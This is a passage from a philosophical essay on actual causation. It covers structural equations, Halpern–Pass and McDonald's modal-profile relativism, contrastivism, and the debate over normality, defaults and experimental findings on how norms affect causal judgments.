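Papineau instead looks to the laws behind the correlations. If W is weight, A is anxiety and H is hypertension, the equations might be:

- W = e<sub>W</sub>
- A = e<sub>A</sub>
- H = aW + bA + e<sub>H</sub>

Each e is a noise term that represents all the other influences in enough detail to make its equation deterministic. These equations alone don't show which way causation runs, because one can rearrange them so that W and A depend on H. But e<sub>H</sub> then appears in the new noise terms for all three variables, so if the original noise terms were statistically independent, the new ones are not.

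Papineau proposes that X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in a chain of dependence within a system of deterministic laws whose noise terms are independent. He admits that one could contrive systems that meet this condition but run against the direction of causation. He would exclude some because they are not genuinely lawlike, others because they don't fit into larger systems of the same kind, and others because they ignore the distinction between large-scale and microscopic quantities.

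If this works, realists can explain the direction of causation without Price's appeal to agents or Lewis's ranking of worlds. Lewis thought his ranking explained why the future depends on the past and not the reverse. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock and fries it. A world where she never cracks it but everything soon afterwards is the same seems to need many miracles, to account for the shell in the bin, the egg in the pan and her memory of cracking it. Adam Elga replied that one small miracle is enough. If we change a few molecules in the pan at five past eight and run the laws backwards, we reach a past that is extremely unlikely but breaks no law, in which a rotten egg became fresh in the pan.

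Papineau's theory is less helpful for explaining actual causation. Jane Doe smokes and gets lung cancer. Smoking causes lung cancer in general, but asbestos might have caused hers, or smoking might have caused it before the asbestos could. To distinguish these cases, Papineau turns to causal models. He suggests holding fixed that some later steps in the process by which asbestos causes cancer never occurred, then asking whether her cancer depended on smoking.

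He grants that leaving a quantity out of a model treats it as part of a fixed background, and that this can change the verdict. He says it is debatable how far such choices "answer to anything beyond pragmatic considerations", but sees no reason to give up causal models. His own theory does not determine which model to use for Suzy and Billy, because if they threw at many bottles and each decided independently whether to throw, both the three-variable and the five-variable equations would describe laws with independent noise.

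### Causation without causal models

Halpern and Pass try to keep the Halpern–Pearl definition's method of holding some facts fixed without requiring a causal model. Their definition applies to any structure in which counterfactuals are true or false, including Lewis's possible worlds. As before, the cause A and the effect B must both be true, and A must include nothing unnecessary. In place of AC2, it requires, roughly, some other true statement C such that, if C were still true and A were false, B would be false.

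This allows causes that the original definition cannot handle, such as Alice's belief that a vaccine is effective. It also allows backtracking counterfactuals, which change the past to make the "if" clause true.

But C must come from a specified language, and the definition is useless if this language is too rich. Suppose Suzy sneezed on the day the bottle shattered. "Suzy sneezed or the bottle did not shatter" is true because she sneezed. If that statement were still true and she had not sneezed, by logic the bottle would not have shattered. Her sneeze passes the test, and any other truth would pass it in the same way.

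Halpern and Pass prove that the definition agrees with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition in every causal model if the language contains only simple statements about the values of variables, joined by "and". In the five-variable model, Suzy's throw is then a cause because C can be "Billy's rock does not hit". But adding a single "or" can change which events count as causes. "Suzy's rock does not hit or Billy's does not" is true, since Billy's did not. Halpern and Pass's rule for such statements in causal models allows one to make it true by supposing that neither rock hits. The bottle then survives if Billy does not throw, so his throw becomes a cause. They note that this result depends heavily on the rule.

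Whether something counts as a cause also depends on how worlds are ranked by closeness. Halpern and Pass describe a structure that respects all five equations, but in which the world closest to ours is one where neither child throws. In that structure, the bottle would not have shattered if Billy had not thrown, so his throw is a cause. A realist can object that this ranking is wrong, since Lewis would not change Suzy's throw merely to remove Billy's. One can also block the result by holding fixed the circumstances that led each child to throw. But then the verdict depends on the ranking or the language, as it previously depended on the model.

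The choice of variables therefore remains, mostly unchanged, as a choice of the basic events from which Halpern and Pass build their language. Under the usual ranking, adding the hits to the list of basic events makes Suzy's throw a cause, just as adding them to the model did. Their version does make the dispute clearer. The worlds can include every fact, whether or not the language mentions it, so the remaining question is which facts one may hold fixed.

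### A privileged language

A realist could answer that one language fits the world's objective structure best. Lewis distinguished natural properties, which reflect real similarities between things, from properties that group things arbitrarily. A standard example of an arbitrary property is "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Salmon proposed to exclude such properties by asking whether a physical detector could pick them out from local observations. Papineau suggests that large-scale quantities are not arbitrary in this way if they display lawlike behaviour.

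Natural properties would help with Suzy's sneeze. Banning the word "or" would not exclude the troublesome statement, because someone could invent a single word for "sneezed or did not shatter". The rule against logically related variables forbids using this word alongside "sneezed" and "shattered", but leaves open which of the three to drop. A preference for natural properties rules out the invented word.

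Naturalness does not help to decide between the three-variable and five-variable models, since hitting a bottle is about as natural as throwing a rock. The realist could include every natural fact in the language. But if the worlds and their ranking stay the same, allowing more simple facts to be held fixed can make a single event a cause and can never stop it from being one. Any unwanted cause in a smaller language would therefore remain in the larger one. Pulling the railway lever is an example. That the left-hand track was empty is as natural a fact as that the train was on the right-hand track. If we may hold the left-hand track empty, and the closest worlds follow the railway's equations, then pulling the lever was a cause of the train's arrival.

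Admitting only the properties of fundamental physics would exclude tracks, but also throws and bottles. One would have to describe each throw as an enormous list of possible particle arrangements joined by "or", which is just the kind of statement the definition has trouble with. Causation may not even appear at this level. Papineau thinks we lose sight of it when we describe a system only in fundamental physical terms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* reports a continuing debate about whether causal notions have any legitimate role in physics.

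Halpern and Pass describe another case that natural properties do not settle. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away is a cause, because the bomb would not have exploded if he had entered the right code. If C may not contain "or", the answer under the new definition depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed. Unless he knew the code, he would almost certainly have got it wrong, so running away was not a cause. Halpern and Pass find this verdict arguably more reasonable, but think the opposite verdict is arguably right if the code has only one digit.

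The difference comes from the statement "Bob ran away or entered the right code." If the language contains it, we may hold it fixed and compare running away with entering the right code; without it, we must compare running away with whatever Bob would otherwise have done. The choice of language therefore determines which alternatives to his action count. We cannot choose the language by its naturalness, because the right code is no more or less natural than any of the wrong ones.

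## Causation as relative to background possibilities but independent of minds

Whether Bob's running away caused the explosion depends on what else he could have done. McDonald accounts for this with causal relativism, the view that causation relates a cause, an effect and a set of background possibilities. The question about Bob has no answer until someone specifies the possibilities, but once they have, the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or wants. McDonald therefore thinks the theory is missing nothing, although to a realist it seems to need something that selects the right alternatives.

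### Modal profiles

McDonald starts by asking what makes a causal model accurate. In one of her examples, flipping a switch up lights one lamp, and flipping it down lights another. The switch moves a piece of copper wire long enough to close either circuit but not both. If we hold the amount of wire fixed, the lamps can't both be on. As with the railway tracks, the rules for choosing variables then require a single variable, with one value for each lamp. But there could have been enough wire to light both lamps at once. If we allow for this, the same rules require two variables, even though the lamps, the switch and the wire are unchanged and only the range of possibilities is different.

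In another example, a pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. If we hold fixed the range of colours the factory makes, a variable for the chip's colour needs only two values, scarlet and cyan, but it needs more if the chip could have been any colour.

The truth of an equation can also depend on what was possible. Suppose a modeller records only whether the chip is red, and uses an equation on which Alice pecks if and only if it is red. Every red chip from this factory is scarlet, so the equation is true if we hold the factory's output fixed. If the chip could have been crimson, the equation is false, because Alice would have ignored a crimson chip. The meaning of "not red" also depends on what was possible. If we hold the factory's output fixed, it means cyan, and otherwise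 it means any colour except the reds.

A "modal profile," in McDonald's terms, specifies which alternatives to the actual situation count as possible. One can think of it as a set of possible worlds, each containing some version of the situation. The easiest way to specify one is to list the facts to hold fixed, such as the amount of wire or the factory's output. Because we can hold different facts fixed, the same situation has many profiles, and a model is accurate only relative to a profile. Gallow also mentions a region of possible situations in his account of structural equations, but he needs it to ensure that one can intervene on a variable without disturbing the other equations. McDonald finds the same kind of relativity in the ordinary rules for choosing variables.

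Giving up causal models would not avoid the problem. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that it affects any theory that reduces actual causation to counterfactuals or to general causal relations, including Lewis's. Dowe's theory is not of this kind because it defines causation in terms of conserved quantities, although he still needs counterfactuals to deal with omissions.

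### The red chip and the biscuits

Realists dealt with conflicting models by counting something as a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model. They could similarly count something as a cause if it is a cause relative to at least one profile, but McDonald thinks this would count too many things as causes.

The chip's being red passes the but-for test as a cause of the peck relative to the profile that holds the factory's output fixed. If passing relative to one profile is enough for causation, then the chip's being red caused Alice to peck, and not just relative to that profile. Yet being red seems too general to be the cause, since the chip could have been red without being scarlet, and then she would not have pecked.

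This example depends on how one evaluates counterfactuals. McDonald takes "if the chip were red, Alice would peck" to be false if there is any possible red chip that Alice would ignore. On Lewis's theory, the closest world in which the chip is red is our own, where she does peck, so the counterfactual is true however many colours were possible. A companion example avoids this difficulty. McDonald (2022), in *Actual Causation*, describes Sophie, a pigeon in the same yard who pecks at anything red. If the chip had not been scarlet, Sophie would not have pecked if the only alternative was cyan, but she would have if the chip had been crimson. Because the chip is scarlet in our own world, Lewis can't evaluate this counterfactual there, so Lewis, like McDonald, has to say which other colours to consider.

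McDonald adapts a case of omission, the Prince and his biscuits, from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. The Queen is away for the day, and the Prince of Wales has agreed to water her plant. He eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:15, and the biscuits are out only during those fifteen minutes, in a tearoom at least twenty minutes away.

If we hold the lock and the layout of the palace fixed, the Prince could not have both eaten the biscuits and watered the plant. A modeller can then use a single variable with one value for eating the biscuits and another for watering the plant. Changing the value from eating to watering saves the plant, so eating the biscuits caused it to wilt. But if he could have done both, the plant could have survived even though he ate the biscuits. Eating them then seems irrelevant, and the cause is his failure to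 water the plant.

The same profile gives an odd result in the other direction. Suppose the biscuits give the Prince a stomach ache. If he had watered the plant, he would have missed the biscuits and felt fine. McDonald's account therefore implies that his not watering the plant caused his stomach ache, relative to the lock and the layout.

This profile has to hold fixed more than the lock and the layout, which prevent the Prince from doing both things but still allow him to do neither. Adding a third value for doing neither doesn't change the verdict on the biscuits, since watering the plant would still have saved it. But it does change the verdict on the stomach ache, because if he might have slept for the quarter of an hour, he could have neglected the plant and felt well. His neglect counts as a cause of the stomach ache only if we also hold fixed that he would do one or the other. Small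 changes to a profile can reverse a verdict, so a vague description of the background may not be enough to settle what caused what.

### Why not ban the awkward profiles?

A realist might hope to exclude the profiles that give strange results. The existing requirement that a model contain only serious possibilities doesn't exclude them, because the problem is that these models leave possibilities out. The factory model omits crimson chips, and the palace model omits the possibility that the Prince does both things. McDonald therefore considers a stronger requirement, that a model represent all the serious possibilities and no others.

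Requiring a model to represent every serious possibility demands far too much if "serious" covers everything that could really have happened. McDonald argues that no single model could represent every possibility, and that if one could, nearly everything would be a direct cause of nearly everything later. The realist therefore needs a narrower standard for which possibilities are serious, and the obvious candidates are how likely a possibility is and how normal it is.

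Neither probability nor normality seems to give one answer. How likely something is can depend on which class of cases we put it in. Alice's chip is a paint chip in this yard, which has almost no chance of being crimson, but it is also a paint chip in general, which has a reasonable chance. Standards of normality vary just as much, and there may be no common scale for comparing them. The gardener's promise raises the same difficulty as before. If the standard includes norms, causation depends on us, but if it leaves them out, it conflicts with many causal judgments.

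McDonald does not think this refutes the realist who wants to restrict the profiles, because any metaphysical theory conflicts with some intuitions and causal judgment is fallible. Psychologists have found that people more readily see a causal connection when the effect happens often. She objects that restricting the profiles was supposed to give every causal question a single answer, and it doesn't, even if one accepts the conflict with intuition.

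She proposes instead that we stop looking for causes "full stop". The Prince's eating the biscuits caused the plant to wilt given the lock and the layout, but not given that he could have done both. Both statements are true, and the claim that his eating them caused the wilting is incomplete without such a qualification. The puzzle about the railway lever has the same solution. Pulling the lever was a cause of the train's arrival given that there could have been a second train, but not given that there could not, so the realist no longer needs a reason to prefer one number of trains.

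### Independent of minds but not determinate

McDonald compares the relativity of causation to that of simultaneity in physics. Two distant events may happen at the same time in one frame of reference and at different times in another. There is no further fact about whether they were really simultaneous, but whether they are simultaneous in a given frame doesn't depend on anyone's opinions or interests.

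In her terms, causation is mind-independent because, once we specify a modal profile, the world settles what caused what. Given the Prince's options, whether his eating the biscuits caused the plant to go unwatered depends on the lock and the distances involved. But causation is not determinate, because no profile is uniquely correct.

The comparison with physics is limited, because physicists can say exactly what a frame of reference is and how to convert measurements from one frame to another. A modal profile is a set of worlds that contain "versions" of the actual situation, and McDonald leaves open what counts as a version. She assumes a generous standard and admits that a precise one is probably needed. A generous standard need not depend on how people describe situations, but if it did, the definition would involve minds. A realist who adopts her view therefore has to say what the standard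 is.

### Contrasts and possibility horizons

Some philosophers had already added further terms to the causal relation. Contrastivists hold that a cause is a cause only in comparison with some alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes theories that add an alternative to the effect, to the cause, or to both. Schaffer's theory adds both, so his causal relation has four terms. Weber and De Bal quote his formula, in which c rather than C\* causes e rather than E\*, where C\* and E\* are sets of alternative events. This pair of contrasts plays the role that the profile plays in McDonald's account.

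Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, gives the example of a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Whether this setting caused them to arrive depends on which other setting we compare it with. It did compared with broken, but not compared with express, since they would have arrived either way. However, setting the switch to local rather than express did cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. The switch was set only once and the passengers arrived only once, so it is hard to explain these different answers by saying that they concern different events.

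The stolen coconut cake fits the same pattern. Lewis had to choose whether to compare the theft with leaving empty-handed or with paying, but a contrastivist can accept both comparisons.

A realist who rejects contrasts can say that setting the switch to local was a cause of the arrival, because at least one alternative would have prevented it. Someone who denies this with the express in mind would be saying something false but helpful. Schaffer calls this position invariantism and doubts that it can explain how people talk. He uses Hilary Putnam's example of visitors from Venus who see a forest fire and blame it on all the oxygen in the atmosphere. Forest rangers would deny that the oxygen caused the fire. An invariantist who thinks the rangers are wrong must explain why the denial sounds right to them. According to Schaffer, the only available explanation is that mentioning oxygen would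 be irrelevant to their conversation. He finds this inadequate and adds that no invariantist has worked it out in any detail.

Contrasts cover less than a modal profile does. In the railway lever case, we can name a contrast for the cause (leaving the lever alone) and one for the effect (the train's not arriving). These contrasts leave open whether there could have been a second train, which is the possibility that changed the verdict. A modal profile includes such facts because it covers the whole situation, not just the cause and the effect. McDonald suggests that her theory may amount to a demanding form of contrastivism with "total contrasts".

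Touborg's theory is closer to McDonald's. Touborg (2018), in *The dual nature of causation*, also defines causation as a relation between three things, and calls the third a possibility horizon. An event causes another within a possibility horizon if it meets two conditions:

- A genuine process connects the cause to the effect.
- The effect depends on the cause, within that horizon, in a way that she calls security-dependence.

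The horizon appears only in the dependence condition. Touborg uses the process condition to separate causes from pre-empted backups, so the lack of a suitable process, not the choice of horizon, should rule out Billy's throw. She uses security-dependence to deal with the many omissions that a simple but-for test would count as causes.

McDonald has no separate condition about processes. She sets out her argument with the but-for test and leaves pre-emption aside, because she holds that a more complicated recipe would not affect the argument. But fixing a modal profile does not settle the case of Suzy and Billy. Suppose we hold fixed that each child's rock will hit the bottle if the bottle is still there. The three-variable and five-variable models are then both accurate relative to the same profile, but they still give different results for Billy. McDonald needs Evident Mediation, her separate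 condition on apt models, to exclude the smaller model.

### Does the choice of profile do all the work?

A pragmatist may think McDonald has conceded the main point. People choose the profile, a different choice can reverse the verdict, and she agrees that they choose with their purposes in mind.

McDonald explains these choices by people's preference for portable causal claims, which hold in many kinds of situation and so support predictions without keeping track of unusual conditions. Not watering plants makes them wilt almost everywhere, but eating biscuits makes them wilt only where the opening hours of a greenhouse and a tearoom coincide, and anyone who relied on this second connection would have to remember the timetable. People therefore naturally interpret "the biscuits caused the plant to wilt" against a profile in which the Prince could have both eaten the biscuits and watered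 the plant, and they reject the claim.

She denies that this makes causation depend on us. On her view, many causal structures are present in the situation, and our purposes determine only which of them we attend to. Whether a causal claim is true therefore depends on the world, even though purposes determine which claim a speaker is making.

The pragmatist could reply that this kind of independence means little. If almost anything is a cause relative to some profile, the facts seem to do little to separate causes from other events, and the choice of profile largely determines which events count as causes. But motion is relative in the same way, since a train passenger has any speed below that of light relative to some frame of reference. We don't create the facts about her speed in each frame, and the abundance of relative causal facts doesn't show that we create those either.

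McDonald's view is harder to distinguish from Halpern and Hitchcock's. They too think that the world fixes the equations once someone has chosen the variables, and that interests guide the choice. The main difference is that Halpern and Pearl make the verdict relative to a model, while McDonald makes it relative to a set of possibilities. On Halpern and Pearl's view, two people who use different variables for Suzy and Billy can both be right about Billy's throw. On McDonald's, if they disagree while having the same possibilities in mind, at least one of them is wrong. This difference depends on Evident Mediation or some other condition to exclude the three-variable model without mentioning anyone's purposes. If no such condition works, choosing a profile will not be enough to fix the verdict, which will still be relative to a model, as the pragmatist holds.

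If a causal claim contains an unstated modal profile, listeners must somehow work out which one the speaker means. On Schaffer's view, they have only two contrasts to recover, and he admits that he knows of no general procedure for finding them. A modal profile contains much more. This makes it less clear that ordinary speakers have been talking about the relative relation all along, though it doesn't show that causation isn't relative.

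### What courts and scientists look for

Realists object that no one who asks about causes wants a relative fact as the answer. A court that asks whether a driver caused a death expects a yes or a no, and an epidemiologist does not expect the answer to a causal question to change with the background possibilities.

As evidence about scientific practice, McDonald can cite a standard textbook on causal modelling by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. They observe that almost any variable would count as a cause of almost any other if every physically possible arrangement were allowed, however unlikely, but that researchers in practice consider only a restricted range of variation. They add that their definitions should strictly be relative to a set of possible values for the other variables, "but we will ignore this formality and trust to context". They are writing about general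 causal relations, but McDonald argues that the point also applies to actual causation for anyone who takes the equations to represent such relations. If so, scientists have been working with relative facts but have seldom needed to say so, because colleagues usually assume the same background possibilities.

Courts may fix the background by rule. According to Weber and De Bal, Schaffer argues that causal claims in law rely on an unstated contrast, which should be lawful conduct. The question about the driver is then whether the victim would have died if the driver had driven lawfully. This question can have a definite answer, since the law determines only which comparison the court makes, not what would have happened on the road.

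That may not satisfy someone like Moore, who wants causation to justify legal responsibility. If the law selects the comparison, two legal systems that impose different duties could reach opposite verdicts on the same crash without either getting the facts wrong. They would need a moral argument, not further investigation of the crash, to decide which comparison should determine responsibility.

"Lawful conduct" does not always pick out one alternative either. Suzy could have acted lawfully by paying for the coconut cake, in which case she would still have fallen ill, or by leaving the shop without it, in which case she would have stayed well. A court deciding whether the theft made her ill would still have to choose between these alternatives.

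## Whether causation depends on what is normal

When a court asks what would have happened if a driver had obeyed the law, it uses a norm to choose what to compare with the actual events. Many philosophers think that judgments of actual causation outside court also depend partly on some idea of what is normal. Their main argument starts from pairs of stories that can be modeled with the same equations and the same values, although different things seem to be causes in each.

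### Two stories with the same equations

In the easier version of the rock story, Billy is ready to throw but holds back because Suzy throws. The comparison case is the hiker who sees a boulder coming, jumps aside and survives. In this version, a second loose boulder sits above the same path, out of his sight, and does not fall. His jump takes him out of the way of both boulders, but if only the second had fallen, he would not have jumped and would have died.

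Gallow, following Ned Hall, shows how to label the variables in a case like the hiker's so that its equations match those for the rocks:

| Variable | Actual value | What 1 means in the rock story | What 1 means in the boulder story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Billy is ready to throw | The second boulder stays put |
| B | 0 | Billy throws | Nothing lands where the hiker was standing |
| C | 1 | Suzy throws | The first boulder falls |
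| D | 1 | Suzy's rock hits the bottle | The hiker jumps aside |
| E | 1 | The bottle shatters | The hiker survives |

The equations given earlier for the rocks now fit both stories:

- B := A ∧ ¬C
- D := C
- E := B ∨ D

In the boulder story, the spot stays clear only if neither boulder falls, the hiker jumps if and only if the first boulder falls, and he survives if the spot stays clear or he jumps. For some variables, 1 now stands for something not happening. The rules for choosing variables allow this, since 0 and 1 are only labels.

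Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, Suzy's throw is again a cause of the shattering, because if we hold B at 0 and set C to 0, D and E are 0 as well. In the boulder story, the same settings mean that the first boulder doesn't fall, something lands on the spot anyway, and the hiker, who has had no warning, dies. Under the definition, the boulder's fall is therefore a cause of his survival, which hardly anyone would accept.

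Any recipe that uses only the equations and the values must treat C = 1 the same way in both stories, because the equations and the values are the same. Anyone who wants different verdicts has to add information to the models or reject at least one of them. Halpern and Hitchcock add information, and they conclude from such pairs that no definition of actual causation can rely on structural equations alone.

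### Defaults and rankings

Philosophers usually add the distinction between default and deviant values that Gallow uses. Hall and Hitchcock (2007) both proposed theories of this kind. In the rock story, the default value of every variable is 0. In the boulder story, the default values of A, B and E are 1, because boulders usually stay put and hikers usually survive. The two models are no longer the same, so a theory such as Gallow's can treat them differently.

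Halpern instead ranks whole situations by how normal they are. As Nappo (2016) explains in *Causal Models and Default*, each complete assignment of values to the variables, w, receives a number κ(w), which is higher for less normal situations. To show that the effect depends on the cause, one may use only situations that are at least as normal as the actual situation, w<sub>@</sub>, which means those with κ(w) ≤ κ(w<sub>@</sub>).

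Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate the idea with a commuter who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day the traffic is unusually bad and he gets home at 6:10. He would have been on time if the traffic had been normal, or if he had left at 5:20. We may consider the possibility of normal traffic because it would have made the day more normal, so the bad traffic is a cause of his lateness. We may not consider the possibility of his leaving early because it would have made the day less normal, so leaving at 5:30 is not a cause.

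The same rule can separate Suzy's throw from the boulder's fall. Her throw counts as a cause because of a situation where nobody throws a rock and the bottle stays whole, which is at least as normal as what happened. The boulder's fall would count as a cause because of a situation where something crushes the hiker although no boulder has fallen. That seems less normal than a boulder falling and a hiker getting out of the way, so the rule excludes it.

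However, this depends on how one ranks the situations. Suppose a situation is more normal the fewer deviant values it includes. What actually happened to the hiker includes three: the boulder fell, it landed where he had been standing, and he jumped. The situation in which he is crushed includes only two, since something lands on the spot and he dies. That situation is more normal than what actually happened, so the boulder's fall is again a cause of his survival.

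Nappo's own example, the bodyguard who puts an antidote in a drink that nobody has poisoned, has a similar problem. Nappo ranks situations by how many substances people have put in the drink, and says that the antidote is then no longer a cause of the victim's survival. But a drink with only poison in it contains one added substance, and so does a drink with only the antidote. The rule therefore allows us to consider the case with poison but no antidote, and under the 2005 definition the antidote is still a cause. To avoid this, one has to add that poisoning a drink is less normal than putting an antidote in it. That is plausible, but it shows how much the result depends on the details of the ranking.

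### Whether defaults can be physical

Adding defaults doesn't by itself make causation depend on us, because a default could be a physical fact. Gallow's example is a neuron that stays dormant unless another neuron stimulates it. In mechanics, a body keeps the same velocity unless a force acts on it. Nappo describes Tim Maudlin's proposal to extend this pattern to other systems, so that a thing's default is whatever it does when nothing outside acts on it.

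Nappo observes that "acting on" something is already a causal notion. This would be a serious problem for anyone who hoped to define all causation in terms of defaults, but less serious for someone who, like Halpern and Pearl, takes the general causal relations in the equations as given and wants to define only actual causation.

Physical defaults are harder to find for people than for neurons. Gallow suggests that which outcome is inertial may depend on other facts. If your food is poisoned, for example, your death may be the inertial outcome. Likewise, once a boulder is rolling towards the hiker, his death may be the inertial outcome. A realist who wants to use the hiker's survival as the default must therefore explain why we should set the default before the boulder falls and not afterwards.

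Halpern and Hitchcock look beyond physical defaults and say that "normal" can refer to moral obligations, social conventions, what is typical of a kind of thing, or statistical frequency, and that all of these matter to causation. At least the social conventions depend on people. McDonald points out that a complete theory would also need an account of which of these standards count and how to weigh them when they conflict.

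Nappo gives cases in which no standard of normality seems to help. In one, an automatic switch sends a train through the mountains or along the sea, with equal probability. Today the sea line is blocked, the switch selects the mountains, and the train arrives. The switch's position seems to be a cause of the arrival, but neither position is more usual, and no rule or physical tendency favours either. If we instead rank whole situations and treat it as more normal for trains to arrive, then the situation in which the train takes the sea line and fails to arrive is less normal than what happened. The rule excludes such less normal situations, so the switch's position does not count as a cause. We can avoid this result by ranking the two situations equally, but Nappo thinks the only reason to do so is that we already want the switch's position to count as a cause.

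In another of Nappo's cases, the mountain line is blocked, and engineers clear it just in time for the train. Clearing it seems to be a cause of the train's arrival. Now suppose the engineers run the clearing system every day as a precaution, so running it is normal. Nappo thinks running the system is still just as much a cause on the day the line is blocked, but a ranking that reflects the engineers' routine could imply otherwise. A defender could choose another standard on which running it remains abnormal, but Nappo objects that so many standards are available that one can "reverse-engineer" a ranking for any verdict.

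This criticism affects the pragmatist less than the realist. A pragmatist can accept that people choose the ranking to suit their question, whereas a realist needs the ranking to be correct before anyone asks what caused what.

### The experiments

Theorists had another reason to add normality. According to *Following the FAD*, a paper that compares theories of actual causation with what people ordinarily judge, purely structural accounts fit ordinary judgments badly because norms notably affect people's judgments.

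The best-known experiment is by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008). They gave a small group of students a story about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both take them. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message, and there are no pens left. The students tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had.

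Since professors routinely take pens, the rule seems to explain the difference better than frequency does. A realist can reply that both people caused the problem and that the students mentioned the cause they disapproved of, as Lewis would expect. But the students rated each person separately, so they could have agreed that both caused it. The experiment is therefore evidence that norms affect whether people call something a cause, and not just which cause they mention. The students might have been wrong, however, so their ratings are not evidence that the assistant's taking a pen was not a cause.

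Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that such judgments are not mistakes. They held that causal judgments help people decide what to change, so people consider alternatives in which things go as they should. People imagine the professor leaving the pen alone, but have little reason to imagine the assistant doing so. To test whether the effect was due to blame, Hitchcock and Knobe used a story in which no one is harmed. A doctor and a pharmacist both sign for a drug, the doctor in breach of hospital policy, and the patient recovers. People were still more willing to say that the doctor's decision caused the recovery than that the pharmacist's did.

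The effect also appears in judgments about the future. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, O'Neill et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which people watched videos and judged what would cause an outcome that had not yet happened. They more often chose something that violated a norm, and the fourth experiment indicated that this was not mainly because they saw it as an agent. Anyone who explains the effect as a reaction to harm must therefore explain why it appears before the outcome.

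### Four explanations of the effect

Psychologists disagree about why norms have this effect. Samland and Waldmann compared three explanations, and more recent work distinguishes a fourth. Each has different consequences for the realist:

- People want to blame the rule-breaker and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify it. If so, the effect is a bias, and actual causation may be free of norms.
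- "Cause" is ambiguous, and people sometimes take a question about causes to be about who is accountable. If so, their answers may not be about causation in the realist's sense.
- Norms affect which alternatives people consider. This is Hitchcock and Knobe's view, but it is also compatible with McDonald's claim that people's purposes determine only which modal profile they have in mind.
- The ordinary concept of a cause is partly a concept of responsibility. If so, people who cite norms are using it correctly, and the realist's norm-free relation is not quite what they mean by "cause".

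Güver and Kneer (2025) tested these explanations in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* by using rules that had nothing to do with the harm. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants in all. In one story, Lauren, who runs special effects at a festival, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody knows the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured.

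In the first experiment, 195 people each read one of four versions. In one, there was no relevant rule. In another, the festival had banned smoking. In a third, it had banned people from going topless, and Mark had come in his underwear. In the last, the organisers had asked everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and Mark had decided not to. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Mark had caused the injuries.

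In the second experiment, 287 people read the version without a rule alongside one of the other versions and rated both. Güver and Kneer then repeated both designs with a new story, in which sparks from a building site set fire to rubbish bags that Mark has left outside his building. The relevant rule forbade leaving things near the entrance. One irrelevant rule required the bags to be blue, and another required them to be tied with a sailor's knot. For this story, 212 people read a single version and 354 compared two.

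The table gives the increase in Mark's causal rating when he broke a rule, compared with the version without a rule. The increase is measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large.

| Rule that Mark broke | Festival, one version each | Festival, two versions compared | Rubbish bags, one version each | Rubbish bags, two versions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
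| Relevant to the harm | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Sensible but irrelevant | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | about 0 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

People who read a single version rated Mark as more of a cause of the injuries when he had refused to wear a green cap. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that norms work by directing attention to relevant alternatives, because the powder would still have caught fire if he had worn the cap. When people could compare the two versions, the effect of the silly rules was no longer statistically significant. More than 80% of those who compared the cap version with the version without a rule gave Mark the same causal rating in both, so by their own standards the cap should not have mattered.

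Güver and Kneer conclude that the effect of irrelevant rules is a bias driven by blame. Among people who read one version, the difference in causal ratings was no longer significant once Güver and Kneer controlled for how much people blamed Mark. Participants rarely thought that he knew about the harm or wanted it, and a further experiment with 960 people indicated that they were not simply judging that he should have foreseen it.

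The analysis of blame is weaker evidence than the comparison between designs. The same people rated blame and causation, so some may have blamed Mark more because they thought he was more of a cause. The comparison is also limited, because people who see two nearly identical stories may try to be consistent instead of thinking harder about causes. But it shows at least that most people don't let a silly rule change their judgments about causation when they see both stories.

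People do seem to stand by the effect of a relevant norm. The smoking ban still made a considerable difference when they compared the two versions, and only about a third gave Mark the same causal rating in both. Güver and Kneer admit that this challenges the view that the whole effect is a bias. They suggest that some biases may persist even after people notice them, as the effects of wording on choices between gambles do.

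### Blanchard and Schaffer's case against defaults

Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer argued in *Cause without Default* (2017) that causal models should not include defaults. Fischer sets out their objections in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*.

They think defaults are unnecessary because a better choice of model gives the right verdict. In the case of the gardener and the Queen, they rely on the rule that a model should include only serious possibilities, since we "just can't imagine the queen stooping to the job" of watering flowers. On this view, what is normal affects which possibilities come to mind, and so which model we use, but it is not part of the causal relation.

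They also think defaults are unclear, because people use several conflicting standards of normality. Defaults "come close to a free parameter", so theorists can set them to get the result they want. Nappo's example of the trains supports this complaint.

Finally, they think that defaults misrepresent the psychology. In their view, people have a norm-free concept of causation, and general biases interfere when they apply it. The later results on silly rules fit this well. A theory that built every effect of norms into causation would imply that refusing to wear a green cap made Mark's smoking more of a cause of the fire, which almost nobody would defend.

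Elsewhere Schaffer argues that the contrasts in a causal claim can explain what others use defaults to explain. This may account for the pen case, since people might compare what the professor did with obeying the rule. But contrasts alone don't distinguish Suzy's case from the boulder's, because in both we compare C = 1 with C = 0 and E = 1 with E = 0, and the equations are the same.

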